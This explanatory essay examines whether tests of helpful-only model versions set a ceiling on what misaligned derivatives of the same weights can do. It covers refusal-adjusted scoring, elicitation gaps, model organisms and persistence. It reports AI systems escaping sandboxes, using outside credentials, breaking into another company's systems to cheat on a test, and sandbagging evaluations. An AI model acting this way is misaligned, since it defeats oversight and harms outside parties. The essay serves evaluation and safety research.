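# Helpful-only models as an upper bound on the dangerous capability of misaligned models

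## What dangerous-capability tests measure, and on which versions of a model

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI model that its developer has trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. Developers usually keep these versions private and use them for testing. Before a release, they want to know whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they learn little about that from a version that refuses to answer. Some researchers also use these tests to draw conclusions about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers do not want. They argue that if the helpful-only version could not do a certain dangerous task, even with good tools and some extra training, then nobody could get the same model to do it by training it to be misaligned. How far this inference holds depends first on what the tests measure and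 which version of the model the testers used.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability test measures how much closer a model would bring someone to causing serious harm. Carter Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), asks what a model can enable a particular actor, or the model itself, to accomplish. He notes that every actor already has some of what they need, such as money, expertise or a laboratory, and the model adds to it. Biology tests can support rather different conclusions about risk. In one study he cites, non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial put 153 participants in a real laboratory and found that mid-2025 models had no significant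 effect on whether they completed the multistage work.

Developers concentrate their tests on a few fields. OpenAI assesses biological threats, cyber threats and AI self-improvement, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's safety documentation. Within a field, the tests range from automated question sets to exercises with human specialists. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions that include images, while the human experts who set the baseline averaged 0.221, according to Anthropic's July 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release). For Claude Mythos 5.1, released that September, Anthropic also had specialists in biology and chemistry try to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate its usefulness from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time.

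Developers then compare the results with danger thresholds, the capability levels at which their own safety policies require stronger protections. Anthropic's "CB-1" threshold, for example, covers a model that could significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon.

### One set of weights, several models

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model has most of the knowledge that later versions use, but it only continues the text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and uses tools. The version meant for release, called the safety-trained model, also refuses or redirects harmful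 requests.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots. Anthropic describes taking them at various points in the training of Mythos 5.1, and mentions a helpful-only version among the variants that existed during training. So when a company says it tested "the model", it may mean any of several versions that share a pretraining run but differ in their later training.

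Product names add some confusion, because some of a released model's safeguards are outside its weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two products as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards around it, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. When Fable's classifiers (separate programs that screen requests) block a cybersecurity request, a different Claude model answers instead. Removing those classifiers does not produce a helpful-only model, because the weights have still been through safety training and the model can still refuse by itself.

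### What a refusal does to a score

Most test scores count correct answers, and a refusal counts as a wrong one. Take a model that could answer 70 of 100 questions about dangerous chemistry, and suppose it refuses 40 of the 100 without regard to how hard they are. It will score about 42. In general, if refusals fall evenly across easy and hard questions,

observed score = true ability × (1 − refusal rate),

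and a score of 42 could equally come from a model that answers everything and knows much less. Nobody can tell the two apart from the score alone. The first model is the more dangerous one, since a user who finds a way round its refusals gets the full 70.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was prone to underperform because of refusals in the red-teaming exercises, the trials with human participants and the automated tests on known biological weapons. Anthropic therefore took several of the published scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot.

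Testers can sometimes avoid refusals by writing questions that do not look like harmful requests. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that probe weapons-relevant knowledge but that models almost never refuse. They then had a language model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that an automated filter rated unsafe. OpenAI's o1 model scored between 70 and 75% on the multiple-choice questions but complied with only 10 to 15% of the open requests. GPT-4o, with similar chemistry knowledge, complied with half. The replies to the open requests alone would have made o1 look much less knowledgeable than GPT-4o.

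### The proposal to publish both results

Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI wanted developers to report results from before and after safety measures are added. Results from the version without safety measures are relevant to the worst case, in which someone steals the weights or a user gets past the refusals. Results from the released version show how well the safety measures hold up in ordinary use, but they give only a lower bound on the possible harm because nobody can try every attack in advance. A model with dangerous abilities and reliable refusals might be acceptable to run on a company's own servers but unsuitable for public release of its weights, and one set of results alone would not show this.

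In 2025 the companies' reporting was patchy. Bowen and colleagues credited OpenAI with detailed comparisons of both versions of o1. Google's published tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safety measures. Anthropic tested a version it called "low-refusal" but did not state how often it refused, and Meta described some tests as running "without guardrails" on models that still refused requests. Practice has since changed, at least in part. Anthropic now states which configuration each section of a system card covers, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating "both models and safeguards at each stage" of development, though it does not commit OpenAI to publishing the paired results.

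Bowen and colleagues define a "pre-mitigation model" as one with no safety measures applied, so that it refuses no requests. It should be at least as capable as the released version on uncontroversial subjects, where the released version wouldn't refuse anyway. Ideally, it would show everything the model can do, though they acknowledge that better prompting or software around the model may still raise its performance.

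The term "pre-mitigation" can be misleading because it suggests an earlier stage of the model that a developer could retrieve from storage, and no such stage may exist. Developers often train for several objectives at once, including refusal, so the model may never be a finished, capable assistant that hasn't yet learned to refuse. In that case, somebody has to make a helpful-only model specially for the test. The method they choose can affect the results, because a clumsy one could damage the abilities being tested.

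### How developers obtain a version that does not refuse

The most direct way to make a helpful-only model is to repeat the post-training without the part that teaches harmlessness. The resulting model has learned to follow instructions and use tools but has had less training, or none, in refusing requests. Companies seldom describe their procedure in detail. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model tested on covert influence campaigns as a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training", a phrase that doesn't specify how much remained.

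A developer can also take the finished safety-trained model and train it a little further on examples of compliance. Bowen and colleagues did this with five of Meta's openly available Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, using a few dozen harmful requests paired with full answers. The models refused between 69 and 99% of a standard set of harmful requests before the extra training, and at most 6% afterwards. Their accuracy on the multiple-choice chemistry questions changed by at most two percentage points, and did not change for the two largest models.

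This is decent evidence that a model can lose its refusals and keep its knowledge, but weaker evidence about what it can do with that knowledge. When the same models had to answer the 39 open requests in their own words, all five refused far less than before, but the share of correct answers rose for only one, from 15 to 23%, stayed level for another and fell for the remaining three. Bowen and colleagues put little trust in those figures because the automated grader made visible mistakes, and they may be right. But multiple-choice recall is a small part of ability, and the result does not settle how compliance training affects longer work.

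An operator with access to the weights can also intervene while the model runs, instead of retraining it. If a recognisable pattern of internal activity accompanies refusals, the operator can damp that pattern and leave the rest of the computation mostly unchanged. As with retraining, the operator has to check that the model hasn't lost useful capabilities too.

None of these methods guarantees a model that always complies, and Anthropic observed that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Developers partly allow for this by testing several versions. For Opus 5, Anthropic used the highest score any snapshot reached on each biological test as its estimate of the model's maximum capability.

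### Being able and being inclined

A locksmith can open the front door of nearly every house in her street, but her neighbours feel safe because they trust her not to do so uninvited. Her skill is a capability, and her likelihood of using it in a given situation is a propensity. If someone asks her to break into a house and she declines, we learn about her propensity but not about her skill with locks.

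In AI models too, capability and the inclination to overstep limits can move in opposite directions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures at Mozilla, which uses Claude models to look for security flaws in its Firefox browser. Anthropic also placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weak sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, where most of the tasks could only be solved by breaking out. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The sandbox result deserves some caution because Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than any of its recent predecessors did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real use harder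 to predict.

Danger and misalignment can occur separately. As Musheno notes in the CSIS guide, a model can do harm by obediently helping a malicious user, and a model can break rules without having the skill to do much damage. The two occurred together in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, for information that would help them cheat.

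A helpful-only model is obedient. It will help with terrible things, but only because a user asks, and its makers have not given it goals of its own. Bowen and colleagues had this kind of misuse in mind, and they acknowledge that their proposal does not address misalignment. Applying the results of helpful-only tests to misaligned models therefore needs a separate argument.

### Models trained to be misaligned

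A misaligned derivative is a model that further training has led to pursue aims its developers do not want. This can happen by accident, when training rewards the wrong behaviour, or by design. Researchers who make such a model in order to study it call it a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists breed to study disease.

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by a team at Anthropic, makes the case for building model organisms. The team wrote that there was then almost no strong empirical evidence about the most worrying failures, such as a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue another goal once it is in use. A model that did this skilfully would also evade the tests meant to catch it. Researchers know what is wrong with a model organism because they put the fault there, so they can check whether a detection method finds it and whether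 a training method removes it. The team also hoped that clear demonstrations would help companies and governments agree on precautions, or show that some of the fears were misplaced.

In one proposed experiment, researchers instruct a model to pursue a bad goal, label its conversations as either training or deployment, and give it a private space for reasoning that the grader never sees. They reward it for answers that look helpful and honest, then switch the label to deployment and check whether the bad goal comes back. In later versions, they give the model less and less help to see how much of the behaviour appears without prompting.

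Such research could create dangerous models that would not otherwise exist. The *Model Organisms of Misalignment* team gave two answers to this worry. First, the best models of 2023 still failed tests of whether they could replicate on their own, so even a malicious one could do little harm. Second, the team planned only to fine-tune existing models and did not expect this to produce "large capabilities increases". The first answer is much weaker now, because Anthropic treats its leading models, as a precaution, as having crossed the CB-1 threshold. The safety of the research therefore depends much more on the second, which was an expectation stated in one sentence and not tested by experiment. If testers have already measured the refusal-free version of a model, can a misaligned model derived from the same weights do more?

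## The case that a misaligned model cannot exceed the tested ceiling

A developer tests several versions of a model, and the highest score any version reaches on each test is the measured ceiling for that test. Some researchers expect that no misaligned derivative of the model would score above the ceiling on any test, even though it would be more willing to do harm.

Intuitively, becoming misaligned doesn't make a model more capable, just as a locksmith who turns to burglary doesn't get better with locks. The claim is modest because it only compares the misaligned model with versions that already exist, so it could be true of a very dangerous model as well as a harmless one.

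### Where the argument comes from

*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to making structured arguments that an AI system is safe, sets out a more general version of this argument, called an inability argument. A red team lists the ways in which users or the system itself could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted them. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safer tasks chosen so that any system that fails them would also fail at the harmful plans. Developers train the system on these tasks, for example with human demonstrations. If the system still fails, if such training reliably brings out what a system can do, and if later modifications don't change the result, then the system is too weak to be dangerous even with its weights published and every restriction removed.

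None of these steps depends on whether the harmful intention comes from a user or from the model. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) connect this to misalignment in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, arguing that a model too weak to cause harm in the hands of skilled people probably can't cause it autonomously either.

In August 2023, Hubinger, Schiefer, Denison and Perez used a short form of this reasoning in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, in their two reassurances about weak models and fine-tuning. They thought that as long as nobody released the model organisms, the remaining danger was that one might influence the researchers directly or escape its data centre. They wanted to start early because the risk would be lowest while models were weak.

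OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) reported that the company's most advanced models, even without safeguards, were still not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. That no longer holds, so the case now rests on the expectation about fine-tuning.

### The four premises

A full defence of the claim needs four premises:

1. The derivative has the same pretrained weights as the tested versions, and a small amount of further training adds little skill.
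2. Refusals are the only thing that hides ability in the tests, so a version that doesn't refuse shows what the model can do.
3. Testers push for high performance harder than misalignment training does.
4. The test tasks cover the harm in question.

The main reason to expect little new skill is that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, whereas the training that produces a model organism is short and about something else. Examples of an assistant concealing a goal, for instance, contain very little virology. Shah and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that post-training generally has a relatively shallow effect. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning puts a "wrapper" around abilities the base model already had, and Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that harmlessness training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply.

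I expect a short course of training in bad goals to be about as shallow, but neither finding proves that fine-tuning cannot teach a new skill. The premise also depends on the fine-tuning being small. It doesn't cover a derivative that someone has trained for weeks to want to break into computer networks and to be good at it. Developers have to measure separately how much capability such training adds, as OpenAI did with the malicious fine-tuning of its gpt-oss models.

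The premise about refusals would be hard to accept if models could easily hide their abilities in other ways. The main worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test. Defenders of the argument can reply that testers may train the model on the test tasks, and that a model rewarded for correct answers over many rounds should end up giving them. Resisting such training looks difficult. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* considers a similar case and notes that the model would have to bias the answers it generates during training so that the resulting weight updates don't change the behaviour it is trying to preserve.

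*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives three conditions for this reply to work. The model must be unable to resist the training. On tasks with several steps, it must also be unable to notice that the test differs from the training examples and start underperforming again. And the training must reward the methods that suit this model. Suppose a model is good at solving mathematical problems by running a simulation but rather poor at deriving exact answers. If the trainers show it only derivations, it will try simulations less often, and its score may understate its ability even though it is not underperforming on purpose.

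The premise about effort compares work done with different aims. Testers use elicitation, which means prompting, tools, extra computing time or training, to get a model's best performance, including high scores on virology tasks. Someone who makes a model organism usually wants a particular bad goal to appear and has no reason to reward those scores.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests for misuse work only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. It judged that the evaluations of the time did not meet this condition, and it doubted that evaluators could match a nation state. But a nation state is a stronger opponent than a team of alignment researchers. Testers who would lose to a nation state may still have pushed a model much harder than the researchers who later give it a hidden goal, so the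 bound on misaligned derivatives could hold where the corresponding bound on misuse fails. *Safety Cases* also requires the red team to be competitive with the AI system at thinking of harmful strategies, which is harder to check.

Developers rely on proxies because they cannot ethically have a model help someone build a real weapon. For this argument, a useful proxy tests something that the harm requires. Anthropic describes one of its tests for Claude Opus 5, in which the model designs RNA sequences, as an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient" for designing new biological sequences. Failing such a test is much more informative than passing it, because a model that can't do a necessary step can't do the whole task, while a model that passes may still lack the other skills involved.

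However, a set of short tests can fail to measure the ability to carry out a long project. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic then had each model plan a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design campaign to produce 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs after giving up on part of the goal, and the other delivered nothing. There were only three runs, and the Opus 5 runs used an early snapshot, but two models with similar test scores can apparently differ a great deal over a day's work. A misaligned derivative might therefore stay below the ceiling on every short test and still accomplish more than the tested versions in practice.

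### How much room for error the argument has

A little algebra shows how the first three premises work together. For a given test, let *B* be the best score that the tested model could reach with perfect elicitation, and let *C* be the measured ceiling. The difference between them, *g* = *B* − *C*, is the elicitation gap. Now suppose that misalignment training adds new skill worth *a* points, and that the derivative falls *u* points short of its own best performance. Its score is *D* = *B* + *a* − *u*, so

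*D* − *C* = *g* + *a* − *u*.

The derivative stays at or below the ceiling whenever *u* ≥ *g* + *a*. If a little training adds little skill, *a* is small. If only refusals hide ability, and the testers have removed them, *g* is small. If the testers try harder to draw out ability than the people who train the derivative, *u* is larger than *g*.

The argument doesn't require perfect testing. Suppose the helpful-only model could score 80% at its best, but testers get only 72% from it, and misalignment training adds one point. The misaligned model could then score 81% in principle. If nobody puts much effort into its prompts and tools, however, it may well score at least nine points lower, in which case the tested ceiling of 72% still holds.

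If someone gives the derivative the same prompts and tools that the testers used, its shortfall may be about eight points, which would put it at 73%. A single point of new skill can therefore disprove the strict claim that no derivative ever scores higher. The 2023 claim by Hubinger and his colleagues that fine-tuning would bring no *large* increase would easily hold in this case. Most safety decisions depend on this looser claim, unless the ceiling is already just below a danger threshold.

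### Taking the highest score

Developers estimate ceilings in different ways, each addressing a different source of error. For Opus 5, Anthropic took the highest score on each biological test from a group of versions that included a helpful-only one. The published ceiling may therefore combine one snapshot's result in virology with another's in DNA design, and may be better overall than any single version. Anthropic's other results for Opus 5 come by default from the final snapshot with its safeguards, so they shouldn't be treated as the same kind of ceiling.

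Reporting the maximum also tends to overestimate capability, which is the safer error for someone who wants to avoid underestimating a dangerous model. Every score contains some luck, and picking the highest of several scores tends to pick a lucky one. If four snapshots would each get 60% in the long run on a test of 100 independent questions, each score has a standard deviation of about five points. If those errors are independent, the highest of the four will average about 65% and fall below 60% only about one time in twenty. More generally, the expected value of the highest score is never lower than the true ability of the best version.

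The margin is fairly small, and it shrinks as tests get longer. With 1,000 questions, the highest of the four scores would average under 62%. Researchers who study misaligned derivatives can also cancel out the margin by accident. If they train 20 derivatives with the same true ability of 60% and report the best result on the 100-question test, that result will average about 69%. This is above the developer's 65%, even though no model has become more capable. For a fair comparison, they would retest the top-scoring derivative on new questions.

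Taking the highest score across versions also does not correct a fault that all the versions share. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for both an ordinary and a helpful-only version of Astra on several biological design tests. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, and OpenAI used the higher figure. On a test of identifying proteins that bind to a target, both versions scored 0.0%, so the maximum was also zero, although the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* recommends further investigation when a larger model suddenly does worse on a test of this kind. Refusals are an unlikely explanation here because the helpful-only version failed as well. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because some earlier snapshots could infer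 a fact about the answers from the name of a variable in the test environment.

### Counting refusals as successes

A developer can also estimate a ceiling from a model that still refuses some questions. OpenAI uses probes (typically small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to find the questions that Astra refused. It then counts those refusals as successes to get what it calls a "conservative upper bound on performance".

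Take a test of 100 tasks on which a model solves 55, refuses 20 and fails 25. There are at least three ways to score it:

| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 55 / 100 | 55% |
| Leave them out | 55 / 80 | 68.75% |
| Count them as successes | 75 / 100 | 75% |

SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra's biological capabilities for OpenAI, leaves refusals out of its scores. This gives an accurate score if the model refuses easy and hard tasks equally often. But models may refuse the most dangerous tasks most often, and nobody knows in advance whether those are also the hardest. Counting every refusal as a success avoids this problem by giving the highest score the model could have achieved on the 20 tasks.

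If refusals are the only thing hiding ability, the model's true score is between 55% and 75%. To score above 75%, a misaligned derivative would have to solve at least one of the 25 tasks that the tested model attempted and failed. Any hidden underperformance must also be among those 25. Some may be real failures of skill. In others, the model may have sandbagged, run out of time or lacked a tool it needed, or the grader may have made a mistake. Someone who doubts the ceiling can review those 25 attempts one by one, which is much more manageable than arguing about the model's abilities in general.

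Refusals substantially affected one of Astra's results. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological threat, Astra answered 38 correctly, refused or gave deliberately incomplete answers to 16, and failed 6. Its raw score was 63.33%, and its adjusted score, which counts those 16 as correct, was 90.00%. OpenAI's indicative threshold was 80%, so the raw score suggested that Astra was below expert level, while the adjusted score suggested that it was not. On the other three tests in the same group, both scores fell on the same side of the threshold.

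The method becomes less useful as refusals increase, and a model that refused everything would have an upper bound of 100%. OpenAI therefore reports results from a helpful-only version in the areas where it has deliberately trained its models to refuse.

OpenAI also describes its capability evaluations as a "lower bound on potential capabilities", because more prompting, fine-tuning or time might bring out more. This is compatible with treating the adjusted score as an upper bound, because that bound covers only what the model would have achieved in that particular test if it had not refused. It doesn't cover what the same model could achieve with better tools, and it doesn't allow for sandbagging, since a deliberately wrong answer still counts as a failure. The *Preparedness Framework* treats sandbagging as a separate problem, for which OpenAI would either find an elicitation method that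 overcomes it or use a conservative upper bound on how the model would have scored without it. In the example above, such a bound would have to give the model credit for some of the 25 failures.

### Matching a motivated attacker

Shah and colleagues want testers to find the score a model could reach with the fine-tuning, prompting and extra computing time that a motivated bad actor would probably use. They also say testers should use a version with no safety measures suppressing its abilities, because anyone who stole the weights could easily remove the refusals. Actively eliciting the model's abilities also checks that nobody has adjusted it to fail the test while keeping the ability.

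Other developers have made similar commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that promises to use fine-tuning, several copies of the model working together, and the tools that bring out the best performance, with resources matching those of the attackers it is worried about. The assessment gave this promise 75% on its scale and called for more detail on the resources the developer assumes attackers have and on how much computing power goes into the fine-tuning.

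Some attackers have resources that no tester can copy. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a nation state may own a private database of software vulnerabilities and train a stolen model on it. To allow for this, the paper suggests setting danger thresholds conservatively, so that a model triggers stronger protections before it is dangerous. It also recommends that independent reviewers see a full record of the elicitation, including transcripts of individual runs.

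Shah and colleagues concede that even against ordinary attackers, there is "no clear boundary" at which testers have done enough, since there will always be some way to improve a model's performance. Testers could put in more effort than any likely attacker, allowing for quality as well as quantity, but Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort that could go into making models safer. They leave open how much effort is enough.

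Shah and colleagues cite Glazunov and Brand, who improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with techniques that included letting models use tools and reason step by step. A ceiling measured without those techniques would have been far too low, and a misaligned derivative with access to them could have exceeded it without learning anything new.

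## The case that the ceiling can be exceeded

Researchers who doubt that helpful-only models set a ceiling have two objections. The first is that a model that fails a test may still have the ability, so the highest recorded score could be well below what another version of the model would reach. The second is that a misaligned model might get more out of the same skills over a long task because it has a goal of its own.

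Neither objection depends on misalignment training teaching a model anything new about viruses or computer networks. A derivative exceeds the ceiling by *g* + *a* − *u*, which can be positive even if the added skill *a* is zero. The elicitation gap *g* may be large because testers missed something, or the derivative's shortfall *u* may be small because it applies high effort to the task.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

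If a model writes a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), the testers know it can do so, but if it fails, they know only that this version failed with the prompts, tools and time they gave it.

A forum comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's post *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, which complained that OpenAI's safety report on o1 mostly described tests of other versions, argued that although eliciting an ability proves a model has it, failing to elicit it hardly ever proves the model lacks it, because nobody can try every reasonable prompt. Anyone who claims that a model can't do something is assuming that the testers have tried as hard as people will after release. The commenter thought this assumption was almost certainly false, because a model gets much more use after release than during testing.

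Further training widens the search. Let *T* be the set of versions that a developer tested, and *V* the set of all versions that someone could produce by training the same weights further. Since *T* is part of *V*,

best true ability in *T* ≤ best true ability in *V*.

Testing more versions of a model can raise the highest score found, but it doesn't make that score an upper limit on what the best version reachable by training could do. Luck aside, Anthropic's highest score among its snapshots of Claude Opus 5 is therefore a lower bound on what that best version could do.

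Even with one version and one set of tools, repeated failure leaves some doubt about whether a model can do a task. A model that fails all 50 attempts could still have a true success rate of nearly 6%, since a model with that rate would fail 50 times in a row about one time in twenty. At that rate, someone who could try 100 times and recognise a success would almost certainly get one. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

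*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* concludes that current methods cannot establish upper bounds. It cites Glazunov and Brand's twentyfold improvement on a cybersecurity benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With their new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. The paper also describes a model that looks safe because it narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task. That model might pick up what it lacks from the material it reads while working, without further training.

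Exceeding the ceiling doesn't always mean that a model is dangerous. Discussing what appears to be the same benchmark, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that the model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities even with the higher score. The developer's mistake was to think that its own low score had ruled them out.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 also describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as "challenging and error-prone", even for expert researchers with a lot of experience of language models. This is part of Anthropic's explanation of why its automated tests may miss improvements that matter in a real laboratory, although it designs them to bring out as much ability as possible. The admission is some evidence that the ceiling can be exceeded, because Anthropic estimates the ceiling from these tests. But it concerns open-ended research,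 which has no answer key, and it's much easier to find out whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question.

The commenter on the o1 post did think that testers could get a reasonable upper bound if they had some advantage over later users, such as access to a model without refusal training or permission to fine-tune the model. OpenAI gave its experts a model without refusal training in its early biology tests. The commenter considered substantial advantages rare, and added that a company's own staff probably start using a model before the pre-release tests begin.

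A helpful-only model gives testers an advantage over the public, but not over someone who trains a misaligned derivative, because that person also has the weights. The bound on derivatives therefore depends heavily on the premise about effort.

### What the bound has to cover

Defenders of the ceiling can reply that the bound only has to cover *M*, the set of versions that misalignment training would plausibly produce. *M* is much smaller than *V*, which includes models that someone has spent months teaching virology.

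Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes a way to make a claimed upper bound precise. The developer specifies which people or models it is worried about, then runs the tests with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in at least as dangerous as any of them. For example, 100 full-time contractors could stand in for lone terrorists, since they would outnumber them and would probably be more skilled. No team could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, whose methods keep improving. The post therefore restricts the claim to a fixed model in fixed conditions and recommends repeating the tests as methods advance. Repeating them only works while the weights stay on secure servers, because a developer cannot recall a model that others already have.

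For a misaligned model, the stand-in could be a helpful-only model with instructions to do the harm. Redwood Research sets out what the developer would then have to argue. It starts with a list of reasons why the stand-in might underperform:

- It might be sandbagging.
- It might have an aversion to harm that nobody trained into it on purpose.
- It might imitate people where another method would work better. If testers tell it to fool a detector that reads its internal activity, it might write what a person would write in reply, instead of working out how to do it.

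The developer next argues that helpful-only training removes any of these habits that appear across many tasks, because the training penalises them wherever they occur. An aversion to harm should disappear if the training includes some dangerous requests. Sandbagging is harder to rule out, since a model could confine it to a few strategically important tasks that the training doesn't include. The developer must either find separate evidence that this isn't happening or train the model on the dangerous task itself.

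This argument gives good reasons to trust a ceiling, but it doesn't prove one. In a forum discussion titled *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, one participant thinks that developers can't get strict guarantees about a model's behaviour but can get probabilistic ones. A developer could estimate a range for the model's ability and take precautions if the top of the range crosses a threshold. Suppose the measured ceiling is 72% and, in past experience, 95% of misaligned derivatives gained less than three points over the tested versions. The developer could then plan for 75%, but would need results from many derivatives to know that the right margin was three points rather than ten.

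Narrowing the claim seems a fair answer for most model organisms, but a weaker one for a model that becomes misaligned by accident. Long reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, might teach it to cheat on difficult programming tasks and also make it much better at programming. A ceiling measured on an earlier snapshot would not cover that model, so the developer would have to test again.

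### A goal as a source of effort

The other objection to the ceiling is that a misaligned model may be more persistent and opportunistic than a helpful-only model with the same skills. It may make many attempts, return after failing, and notice easier routes to its goal.

A helpful-only model may settle for a partial result or report that the task is impossible. A model with its own reasons for wanting the outcome might keep going, accept some risk of detection, or look for an approach nobody had mentioned. Its effective capability, meaning what its skill and persistence let it accomplish in practice, would then be higher even though its skill was the same.

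*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that tests may miss some of what a misaligned system can do. To assess misuse, evaluators need to find only the abilities that human attackers could bring out. But a misaligned system acting by itself may be much better at using its abilities than evaluators are at eliciting them.

Small differences in persistence add up over a long task. If a model has the same chance *q* of giving up at every step, the chance that it gets through *n* steps without giving up is (1 − *q*)ⁿ:

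| Chance of giving up at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

If testers run each of these models 20 times on a 10-step task, they can expect the less persistent one to finish about 18 times and the other about 20 times, a difference that could easily be luck. On a 300-step task, they can expect the less persistent model to finish about once and the other about 15 times.

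To add skill to the example, we can suppose that either model would solve the task 60% of the time if it never gave up. The models then score 54% and 59% on the short task, and 3% and 44% on the long one. A developer that had measured a ceiling of 54% on short tasks, and then saw a derivative score 59%, might reasonably ignore the five-point difference, and it would have no warning of the larger difference on long tasks.

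### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula is adapted from Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), where it covers every kind of failure, not only giving up. Ord used results from METR, a research organisation that measures AI agents by how long their tasks take a human. He found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time fitted the data fairly well. Each agent then has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In the example above, the half-lives would be 69 steps and 693 steps.

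Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of many independent steps, and an agent that fails any of them fails the whole task. This assumes that agents seldom recover from mistakes, and it implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 80% lengths were four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, a larger difference than Ord's explanation implies.

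In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later concluded that an agent's chance of failing at each step probably falls as it gets further into a task. If the chance of giving up falls too, a model that starts with a 1% chance per step will get through 300 steps more often than the table shows, and motivation will make less difference.

But Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the decline may come from mixing different tasks. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of failing at each step on half its tasks and a 0.1% chance on the other half. The average starts at 1.05%. After 100 steps, most runs on the harder tasks have failed, so the average among the remaining runs is about 0.34%, although the chance of failure hasn't changed within any task. Zhao proves that curves of the usual shape can occur even if the chance of failure rises during each task.

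Running the same task repeatedly gives some of the missing information. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found evidence in an older release of the data against a constant or falling failure rate for five leading models. This finding depended on assumptions that could not be checked against the data, and in the newer release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. It is still unclear whether the failure rate is constant, falling or rising.

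The arithmetic also makes the simplifying assumptions that giving up is final, that every step is equally discouraging, and that a model that keeps working makes progress. The last assumption can fail, as when Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work in Anthropic's protein-design trial. The formula leaves out risk-taking and the search for openings, either of which could expose a misaligned model before it achieves anything. The rates of 1% and 0.1% are illustrative, not measured from a helpful-only model and its misaligned derivative.

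### Supplying the drive from outside

Defenders of the ceiling can answer that testers can make a helpful-only model as persistent as they need by telling it to keep going, without using a misaligned model. *EnvOpt* (2026), which uses a research agent to improve the software environment of other agents, includes instructions that the agent must "not stop early" and should treat its first improvement as the start of the work.

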